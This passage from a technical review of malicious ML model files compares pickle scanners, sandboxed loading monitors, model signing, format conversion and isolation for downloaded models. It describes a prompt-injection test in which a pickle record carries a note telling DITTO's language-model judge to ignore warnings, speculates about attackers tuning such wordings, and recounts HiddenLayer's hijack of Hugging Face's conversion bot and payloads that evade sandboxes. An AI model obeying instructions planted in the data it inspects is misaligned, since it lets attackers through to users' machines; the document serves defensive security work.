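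YOLO models accounted for 44 of the 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute most of these to inconsistent naming. For example, a file might refer to `models.common.Conv` when the allowlist has the same class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Other models failed because somebody had attached extra information after creating them, or because they relied on a class from an older version of the library. Two speech models loaded but then opened another pickle that needed a forbidden function.

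Many of these failures look fixable, though someone would have to fix them library by library. The researchers had already helped PickleBall by hand, editing a few lines of some libraries and copying type information into a form the analysis could read. A company that tried PickleBall on an unfamiliar library might get worse results.

Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so an attacker who poisons the library can get a dangerous function onto the allowlist. This is true, but a user with a poisoned library is already at risk before loading any model. Their stronger objection is about maintenance, since every library update may require a new allowlist. They also write that PickleBall depends on models verified as harmless, which seems to be a misunderstanding. Kellas and colleagues used such models to test the allowlists, not to create them.

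### SafePickle: what does the pickle look like?

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues developed, needs no information about the library. It lists the opcodes in a pickle without running them and calculates how often each one appears:

share of an opcode = number of times it appears / total number of opcodes

SafePickle's classifier receives only these shares as input. The researchers trained several classifiers on labelled files. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and takes less than a millisecond per file.

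The researchers used 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and set some aside for testing. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 130 harmless and 16 malicious files, in which the random forest passed 126 of the harmless files and caught 14 of the malicious ones. The classifiers also caught nine files packed in ways that had defeated other scanners, and five working pieces of malware.

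Ohayon and colleagues summarise the results with an F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A perfect scanner scores 100%. The researchers report 90.01% for SafePickle's random forest and 62.75% for the best existing scanner, but these figures are calculated differently. The scores for scanners such as PickleScan and ClamAV cover only the detection of malicious files, while the random forest's score is averaged with a similar score for recognising harmless files (97.7%). Its score for detecting malicious files is 82.4%, based on 14 attacks caught, two missed and four false alarms. SafePickle still scores higher than the existing scanners, but by less than the paper suggests.

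The random forest that Ohayon and colleagues trained on their own files did much worse on PickleBall's, where it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 score of 81.22% for this test, compared with 76.09% for PickleBall, but the rates they give imply a score below 60%. A random forest trained on PickleBall's own collection flagged only about 4% of the harmless files. The first classifier had apparently learned more about what its training files looked like than about what makes a pickle malicious.

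This result is likely when the classifier receives no function names or arguments. The 35-byte greeting contains six different opcodes, each appearing once. Replacing `os.system` with `len`, which only counts the characters in the text, leaves each opcode's share unchanged, so SafePickle could not tell the two files apart.

An attacker could also hide a few malicious opcodes among many ordinary ones. Adding five opcodes to a pickle that already has 3,000 changes each opcode's share of the total by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ohayon and colleagues leave tests against deliberately altered shares for future work.

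### DITTO: how does the pickle use each function?

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines the arguments of each suspicious call and what the pickle does with the result. It first lets the real loader, such as `torch.load`, find the pickle inside the model file. This avoids the errors other scanners make when they unpack a file differently from the loader. DITTO then intercepts the pickle before Python can run it.

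It processes the opcodes with its own imitation of the pickle machine. This carries out harmless steps, such as building a list, but doesn't import, call or change anything outside PyTorch's weights-only allowlist. It records a placeholder instead. For the greeting, the record would be roughly:

- V1 = import `os.system`
- V2 = call V1 with the text `echo hello world`

DITTO never makes the call, so nothing appears on the screen. If a later opcode used V2, the record would include that too. DITTO also tracks changes to the table that lets a pickle refer to a function by number. ModelScan had missed dangerous functions referred to in this way.

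A large model can produce thousands of these steps, most of them irrelevant. DITTO starts from each suspicious operation, traces the placeholders back to their origins, and discards everything else. This reduced the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. For one malicious model, two of 258 steps remained, one that imported `eval` and one that called it on the attacker's text.

A large language model, by default the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, does the final analysis. It is instructed that a harmless model should call functions only to load its own structure and weights. The language model must explain how the pickle uses each suspicious function and then choose between "likely benign" and "likely malicious".

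Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, the same 959 harmless and 92 malicious files they had used to test the existing scanners. It processed every file and caught all 92 malicious ones in each of three runs. It raised about seven false alarms per run, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. Its F1 score was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for the best of the three existing scanners. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file, and the language model accounted for about 96% of that time.

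The researchers read all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In 13 cases, the record lacked the information needed to show that an operation was harmless. In the other seven, the language model's verdict contradicted its explanation. For example, one explanation described an ordinary reconstruction step in an NVIDIA model and identified nothing malicious, but the verdict was "likely malicious". The same kind of mistake could presumably cause the language model to miss an attack.

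DITTO's accuracy depended heavily on the language model it used. It made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, although the records were prepared in the same way for both. Qin and colleagues explain that the 24 files were obvious demonstrations, such as ones that ran a command to print a message. These files may have been harmless, as GPT-4.1-nano judged, but the prompt told it to treat any unnecessary action as malicious.

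### How much can 92 malicious files show?

DITTO caught all 92 attacks, but it could still miss around 3% of attacks in general, even if those 92 are a random sample of independent attacks. A scanner that misses 3.2% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching 92 out of 92.

PickleBench has 92 malicious files, but the number of distinct attacks is probably well below that. Qin and colleagues made nine of the files, seven of which contain essentially the same payload in different packaging. The other 83 came from PickleBall's collection, which drew partly on work by Casey and colleagues, who had found 14 malicious files on Hugging Face. Nine of those 14 contained the same reverse shell with different addresses.

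Many of the files also do no damage. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) inspected PickleBall's malicious files, found one labelling mistake and reclassified another 21 as harmless. Eighteen of the 21 did little more than print a message. Another always stopped with an error before its payload could run. Qin and colleagues removed the mislabelled file from PickleBench but apparently kept the other 21.

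There is a good case for keeping them, since a model has no need to print a stranger's message and a slightly different file could do something worse. But catching them is weak evidence of how DITTO would handle carefully disguised code that steals passwords.

None of the 92 files was designed to mislead the language model. However, the record includes text from the pickle, so an attacker could put instructions to the model there, a technique called prompt injection. Qin and colleagues tried this once, hiding a call to `os.system` among more than 800 other steps and adding a note that described the operations as a normal part of starting PyTorch, with an instruction to ignore warnings. DITTO still identified the attack.

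One failed attempt is weak evidence of resistance. DITTO's code and the default language model's weights are public, so an attacker could privately try thousands of wordings and upload only a file that passed. An attacker could also hide the malicious steps in a very long record. The longest record in the tests was already about 196,000 tokens (pieces of text), which is more than some language models accept.

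Qin and colleagues point out that DITTO also produces its shortened record, which a person can check without relying on the language model. This should help with doubtful alerts but will help less with a successful prompt injection, because few people will read the record of a file that DITTO has rated "likely benign".

### Loading the model and watching it

Dynamic tools load the model in an isolated environment and record what it does. Most monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Like endpoint monitoring, this detects an attack by its behaviour, but it can do so before the model reaches a user's machine.

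Casey and colleagues built an early tool of this kind, ModelTracer. They loaded 12,973 files in a container and recorded Python function calls and system calls. ModelTracer flagged a file if it opened or used a network connection, started a program, changed a file's permissions, or called `exec` or `eval`. Only 14 of the 86 flagged files were malicious. The other 72 had briefly opened a connection point on the local machine, probably to test whether networking was available.

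The researchers then checked 383 random files by hand and found no missed attacks, but at the rate they had measured, a sample of that size would probably have contained no malicious files anyway. Kellas and colleagues later gave ModelTracer 84 malicious files, and it missed 40, partly because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

Ravia presented a similar method at the Black Hat USA conference in 2025. The method runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and looks for operations that loading or using a model doesn't require. It doesn't need to recognise the obscure MLflow function, because running a command through that function causes the same activity in the operating system as running it any other way. Cato Networks sells security products, and Ravia gives neither error rates nor the number of models tested. The method is plausible, but the article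 doesn't show how well it works.

Digregorio and colleagues provide much better evidence. Their tool, MOAT, has a list of expected actions and flags everything else. Such a list is feasible for PyTorch because it does much the same things whichever model it loads. It would be difficult to write one for software in general, since a text editor and a web browser legitimately do very different things.

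To build the list, the researchers ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. They needed only 27 entries to cover PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. MOAT loads the necessary libraries before it starts recording, so their start-up activity doesn't cause false alarms as it does in ModelTracer.

MOAT examined 77,974 files from Hugging Face and flagged 23. The researchers inspected all 23 and confirmed that they were malicious. MOAT also detected all 31 demonstration attacks in separate tests, including some that ran only when the model received an input.

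Nobody knows how many malicious files MOAT missed on Hugging Face, because the researchers inspected only the ones it flagged. They also left out about 12% of the files they collected because those needed additional software to load. The large scan covered only loading, so it would have missed a payload that ran only when the model received its first input.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which also gives each model an artificial input. It links every system call to the step that caused it, to separate the model's actions from those of the surrounding software. ModelShield scanned 145,000 models from three hubs, at a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One had been downloaded 108 times and contained a reverse shell that had gone undetected for three days.

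PickleScan caught 56% of these 41 models and Fickling caught 80%. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 include only attacks that ModelShield caught, but it still shows that scanners that rely on names missed a substantial number of malicious models on a public hub.

### What would the false alarms cost?

Qin and colleagues' survey of new, popular repositories found 9,544 pickle files. Scanning them would produce about 2,400 false alerts at PickleScan's false-positive rate of 25.1%, and about 67 at DITTO's rate of 0.7%.

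MOAT found one malicious file in about 3,400. At that rate, 9,544 files would include about three. Popular repositories probably have fewer, since more people look at them, and Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in the 706 files they inspected by hand. The true number of malicious files among the 9,544 may well be one or none.

| Scanner | False alerts | Alerts that are right, if one file is malicious | Alerts that are right, if three files are malicious |
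|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | About 2,400 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| DITTO | About 67 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 23 |

The table assumes that both scanners catch every malicious file. The 25.1% comes from the same 706 files, which were not typical, but it seems roughly right for the whole group. Hugging Face had labelled 3,019 of the 9,544 files "caution" or "unsafe".

DITTO's improvement matters because a small team could review 67 files but would struggle with 2,400. Even so, almost every alert would be false. With three malicious files, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half of the alerts to be right. MOAT may already be below that, since it raised no false alarms on almost 78,000 files.

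### Why no scanner can always be right

Ravia argues that scanners can't reliably work out what code does without running it, and calls the problem "NP-hard". That term usually suggests a problem that computers can solve but that may take them impractically long. This problem is harder because it is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

No scanner can always finish and correctly predict whether any given program will attack. If one could, an attacker could write a program that runs the scanner on itself, then attacks if the scanner labels it harmless and does nothing if the scanner labels it malicious. The scanner would be wrong either way.

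A pickle's own opcodes can't loop, so DITTO's imitation of the pickle machine always reaches the end. This problem appears when a pickle passes text to `exec` or includes a complete Python function, because that code can do anything a program can. Ravia put a function in a model to assemble the words `__import__` and `os` from fragments and then run a command, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it.

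The argument rules out only a scanner that never misses malicious code and never flags harmless code, whatever program it checks. A scanner could still catch this particular trick, or flag every file containing a Python function. Flagging every such file would catch all attacks of this type, but it would also flag many harmless models with unusual designs.

A scanner can run the code in a sandbox instead of predicting what it will do, but this reveals only what happens during that run, which can depend on the machine. Digregorio and colleagues had to leave out three malicious files because their payloads needed Windows and the tests ran on Linux. Another of PickleBall's samples did nothing because the script it tried to run was missing.

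An attacker can write a payload that runs only on a certain date or on a computer with a certain name. The payload might also look for signs of a sandbox and behave normally if it finds any. MOAT has no defence against this, although Digregorio and colleagues knew of no published model that tried it. ModelShield records system calls from inside the operating system's kernel, where the payload can't see the monitoring, but this doesn't help if the payload is waiting for a date.

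### Restricting what may run

A restricted loader such as PickleBall only has to check whether a name is on its list of allowed names, which it can always do. It doesn't have to predict whether an unlisted function would be harmful. It also keeps checking on the user's machine, so staying inactive during an earlier scan doesn't help a payload get past it.

A list of permitted functions works only if the functions on it are safe with any arguments and in any order. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though in 2025 they knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader. Pradhan and colleagues have since reported an attack that gets past the weights-only loader's default list. Shorter lists leave less to check, which is one advantage of PickleBall's separate list of permitted calls.

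However, the loader also rejects harmless models that need something nobody anticipated. In Kellas and colleagues' test, PickleBall rejected one harmless model in five, and the weights-only loader rejected more than one in three. The weights-only loader rejected all 18 flair models, and flair's developers responded by turning the restriction off inside their own loading function. The restriction therefore doesn't protect someone who loads a flair model in the recommended way, even with a version of PyTorch that switches it on by default.

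## What checks should a model pass between download and use?

Suppose a company wants a small language model to summarise customer complaints, and a developer finds one on Hugging Face. The repository contains the weights as a PyTorch file, a GGUF copy of the same model, a configuration file, tokenizer files, a README and a Python script. One team wants to train the PyTorch version further, and another wants to run the GGUF version on laptops. Any single scanner could miss an attack somewhere in this repository, so the company needs a series of checks that doesn't rely on any one tool.

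Official guidance covers some of the checks a model should pass before use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it, and to keep a registry of the specific versions they have verified, tested and approved. It published this non-binding guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it in March 2026.

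### Fix the version and list the files

The company should first choose one commit and record its full identifier, because a publisher can alter a model after a clean scan, as Mir2k did. If the configuration refers to a second repository, as in the Transformers kernel attack, the company must also choose and check a commit there.

Cloudsmith, which sells an artefact repository, stores each commit as a separate, immutable version identified by its hash, according to its *Hugging Face Registry*. A developer can still request `main`, in which case Cloudsmith looks up the commit that `main` currently points to. The sample download code in Cloudsmith's *Hugging Face Repository* requests `main`. To fix the version, the customer has to put the commit hash in its own programs.

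Next, the company should download the whole commit to an isolated store, without loading anything, and list every file with its size, SHA-256 checksum and format. It should identify the format from the file's contents, because a misleading extension can fool a scanner. GGUF files and ZIP archives start with a signature. Safetensors files don't, but a scanner can check for a valid header. ModelAudit, an open-source scanner with a separate checker for each format, does this for ambiguous `.bin` files. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the pickle checker handles a `.bin` file when it contains pickle data.

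The process should stop if a file fits no known format or fits two. The company can also delete any file that neither team needs. If nobody plans to run the Python script, deleting it is safer than trying to prove it harmless.

### Scan everything, and reject what the scanner can't finish

Each remaining file needs a scanner suited to its type. The PyTorch file needs one that reads the pickle program and, ideally, examines how it uses each function. The GGUF file needs a check of its chat template and of any bytes after the last tensor. The configuration needs a search for fields such as `auto_map` that lead to code. Any Python file, such as the `loader.py` that HiddenLayer found in the fake OpenAI repository, needs an ordinary source-code scan.

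A scan can also end without a result because a file was too large, the scanner crashed or the scan timed out. The company should treat any of these as a failure and keep the model in quarantine until a scanner has successfully checked every file.

Cloudsmith can quarantine a model automatically, using rules that the customer writes or adapts. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* gives several examples, including a rule that uses scan results imported from Hugging Face and quarantines a model if any of Hugging Face's scanners has found it unsafe. This is convenient, but the rule can't catch threats that are missing from those results. It checks for an unsafe result, so a customer would probably need another rule for the pickle files that have no valid result.

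A second sample rule quarantines risky formats, including pickle, PyTorch, Keras and ZIP files. It would hold back the PyTorch file in the example whether or not it was malicious. That is a reasonable default if the company can convert such files, but otherwise developers would soon ask for exceptions.

The sample rule for trusted publishers is harder to recommend. It runs first, and if the publisher is on an approved list, Cloudsmith releases the model and skips every later rule. An attacker who steals an approved publisher's account would avoid all the other checks. Requiring both an approved publisher and a clean scan would be safer. The rule does not apply to models that employees upload directly to Cloudsmith, because these lack verified publisher information from the hub. They presumably lack the hub's scan results too, so the company needs its own scanner for them.

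Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner that can examine a company's stored copy of a model. Since January 2026 it has supported models in JFrog Artifactory and GitLab's model registry, according to the vendor's announcement, *Model Security Adds Support for Two New Model Sources*. It supports all three kinds of Artifactory repository that may hold models, including generic repositories, where JFrog's own scanner doesn't check models for malware. The announcement lists checks for malicious deserialisation, backdoors in the neural network, licence terms and insecure formats. It doesn't mention scripts stored beside the weights, so a customer should test whether the scanner examines them.

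### Attach the verdict to the files

An approval should record the commit, the checksum of every file, and each scanner's version and rule date. The system that runs the model can then recalculate the checksums and refuse any file whose checksum isn't in the approval. This blocks files replaced after approval and keeps a clean verdict on the GGUF copy from being applied to the PyTorch file in the same folder.

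Checksums do not identify the publisher, but a digital signature can. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software calculates a checksum for every file, including the configuration and tokenizer, and puts them all in a list called a manifest.
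2. The software signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
3. The recipient's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates the checksums and compares them with the manifest.

A publisher can sign a model with its existing keys or certificates. OpenSSF recommends another method, Sigstore, in which the publisher logs in with an account and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that identity, so it has no permanent key to protect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the recipient to enter the identity they expect. Without this check, an attacker could sign a malicious model under their own name and the signature would be valid.

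Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, creates a signature during upload and checks it on its own servers. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. Its instructions warn users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified a file before they check the signature. Checking for added files is useful because an extra Python file can be as dangerous as a changed one.

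Recipients still have to check models themselves. In OpenSSF's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes a future in which PyTorch and similar libraries verify models before loading them.

A valid signature shows that the expected publisher signed these exact files, but not that the files are harmless. The malicious release of keyv had a valid signed record. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with a saved model. A signature made after that kind of sabotage would also be valid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise says that checksums and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

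### What conversion removes

The company can remove some threats without detecting them. Converting the PyTorch file to safetensors copies the tensors into a new file and leaves the pickle program behind. The GGUF file has no pickle program, but a tool such as Malspark's gguf-radar can rebuild it by copying only the parts a loader needs. Düzgün describes four places in a GGUF file where someone can hide data, two of which real attackers have used, and reports that gguf-radar cleans all four without changing the weights.

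| Threat | After conversion to safetensors | After rebuilding the GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | Gone | Never present |
| Extra bytes after the last tensor | Gone | Gone |
| Malicious chat template | Still in its separate file | Gone, if the tool cleans or replaces the template |
| Program hidden inside the weights | Still there | Still there |
| Harmful behaviour from training | Still there | Still there |
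| Scripts beside the weights | Still there | Still there |

A replacement chat template has to match the model's training, so the best choice is probably one from the original publisher that somebody has read. For data hidden in the weights, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests compressing, pruning (removing some weights) or fine-tuning the model. These changes may break up the hidden program but often make the model worse.

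Conversion also loses anything in the pickle that isn't a tensor. This is no problem for a plain table of weights, but if a YOLO file stores whole objects, someone may first have to rebuild the model from its library's code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre writes that safe formats and weights-only loading "rarely have significant downsides". That seems right for new models but optimistic for old ones, because the weights-only loader rejects many harmless pickles.

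The new file also has a new checksum, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The company should therefore check the signature before converting the model, then scan the result and sign it with its own key. OpenSSF is working on a way to link a converted model to its original. Version 2 of its signing format is meant to hold several signed statements in one file, such as one recording that model B is a quantised copy of model A. The developers are still debating the layout. One proposal puts each statement on a separate line, but somebody could then delete a line.

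### Why the converter needs its own isolation

A converter normally has to load a pickle before it can save the tensors in another format, so it can run the code it is supposed to remove. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) listed this weakness in the safetensors conversion program. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) showed how an attacker could use it to hijack Hugging Face's public conversion service.

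Anyone could ask the service to convert a public repository, including someone else's. The service loaded the PyTorch file with an unrestricted `torch.load`, saved the weights as safetensors, and used an official account called SFconvertbot to propose the new file to the repository's owner.

The researchers added code to a copy of the AlexNet image classifier and first tried it on their own copy of the converter. The code ran, but the conversion failed because the converter rejected any result whose size differed from the original by more than 1%. They then changed the payload to replace the running converter's size check with a harmless function that took the same inputs. Hugging Face's live service then converted the malicious model and proposed the result as usual.

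The bot's access token was in an environment variable in the same container, where the payload could read it. The researchers also got the converter to contact an outside server, so an attacker could have sent the token there and then proposed changes to any repository in the bot's name. The researchers did not take the token. Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted changes from it.

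The researchers also changed a function in a replica of the service, and the change was still there after they reloaded the page. On the real service, such a change would have let one malicious model tamper with every model converted after it.

The service ran in a container, which protected most of Hugging Face's own systems. But the container held a valuable token, had network access and apparently kept running between jobs. A company's converter should have no credentials or network access, and should run in a new container for each model. A separate program outside the container can collect the result and upload it. Using the weights-only loader inside the container adds another barrier for the many models it accepts.

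Even then, the company can't fully trust the output, because a payload could have swapped the weights during conversion. Another tool could compare the raw numbers in a current PyTorch file with those in the new file, without running any pickle code. Testing the converted model's accuracy would catch cruder changes.

GGUF converters need isolation too, although they don't run pickle code. *Bleeding Llama* describes a malicious GGUF file that declares a tensor larger than the data it contains. When a server quantises the file, it reserves memory for the declared size but fills only part of it. The rest still holds earlier data, which the attacker may be able to recover. A converter that handles one model and then shuts down has much less data in memory to leak.

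### Load the model with little access

A model that passes every scan can still contain an attack nobody has seen before, so the program that loads it should have as few permissions as possible. The team running the GGUF version should use an ordinary user account that can read the model's folder but not change it, and that has no access to passwords or other projects. PyTorch's weights-only restriction should stay on, and Transformers' `trust_remote_code` should stay off.

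The loading program also shouldn't be able to open connections to the internet. A server has to accept requests and return answers, but a downloaded model rarely needs to make outgoing connections. Blocking them would stop a reverse shell, the upload of stolen passwords and the download of a kernel from another repository. It would also expose programs that quietly fetch a second model the first time they run, because the download would fail.

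A model should first load on a test machine with the same software as the real one, while a monitor checks for unexpected actions, as MOAT does. The test should also run the model on some ordinary inputs.

Cloudsmith and Palo Alto Networks' scanner both work on stored files, so the customer has to arrange this isolation. Official guidance is less direct about isolation than about file formats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends quarantining outside data in isolation and giving AI software minimal permissions, but it doesn't apply either measure specifically to model files. Both measures make sense for model files because a model file may turn out to be a program.

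Isolation doesn't help if the model persuades a person to run a command on another computer, as the Mir2k models tried to do. If the model controls an agent, the agent's tools also need limits, because they may have far more access than the model's container.

### Scan again when something changes

A new commit should go through the whole procedure, even if the publisher describes it as a small correction. The company should also rescan its existing models when a scanner gets new rules. Stored checksums save some work, because one verdict applies to every identical copy. The company should test models again when it updates a loading library, since the new version may treat the same file differently.

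When a model turns out to be malicious, the company has to find every system that uses it or a model derived from it. This is the main use of a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum information that an SBOM for an AI system should contain. For each model, it includes:

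- the name, producer, version and date
- an identifier, which can be a commit hash
- a checksum and the method used to calculate it
- the model's origins, including any model it was fine-tuned from
- the licence, training methods and known limitations

The list is voluntary, and according to it, an SBOM needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners to provide much protection. An SBOM can also follow the list and still contain too little information to be useful. The checksum may cover the weights alone, leaving out a malicious `loader.py`, and the person preparing the SBOM may enter "unknown" if they don't have the file. A company that wants to use its SBOM for security should list a checksum for every file.

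The G7's list supplements the general requirements for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. CycloneDX, a standard format for these inventories, has had a guide to AI models since March. OpenSSF wants to generate the inventories automatically from signed statements and load them into GUAC, a tool that maps how components depend on each other. If a company withdrew a model or dataset, GUAC could then list everything built from it. This would require publishers to sign much more than they do now.

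### How much work is it?

A hub needs a lot of machine time to read every byte of every model. The 226,310 repositories with GGUF files in Malspark's scan hold about 2.56 petabytes, an average of roughly 11 GB each. One machine reading 1 GB per second would need about 30 days to read them all once. Thirty machines could do it in a day if each received files at that speed.

Many useful checks need only a small part of the file:

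| Check | What the scanner has to read |
|---|---|
| Tensor sizes and positions in GGUF or safetensors | Header |
| Extra bytes after the last tensor | Header and the file's total length |
| Chat template in GGUF | Header |
| Imports in a current PyTorch file | The archive's index and `data.pkl` |
| Python scripts and configuration | Those small files in full |
| Checksum | Whole file |
| Antivirus signatures | Usually the whole file |
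| Data hidden in the weights | All or most of the file |

A scanner that read only the first 20 MB of one GGUF file in each repository, about as much as Hodgkinson's scanner read, would read about 4.5 terabytes in total. The same machine could do that in 75 minutes. c4nary, the tool behind the *Canary* audit, has worked at nearly this scale. It analysed 137,698 chat templates from an inventory of 192,032 repositories and parsed another 52,378 GGUF headers that contained no template. A hub could run checks like these on every upload and reserve full reads for new or suspicious files.

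Even reading every file in full takes a single company little time. An 11 GB model takes 11 seconds at 1 GB per second, and a hundred such models take less than 20 minutes. Conversion and a monitored test run add some computing time, and keeping both the original and the converted file takes more storage. Staff time is likely to cost more, because somebody has to review the alerts, repair models that break during conversion and decide what to do when a team needs a rejected model.
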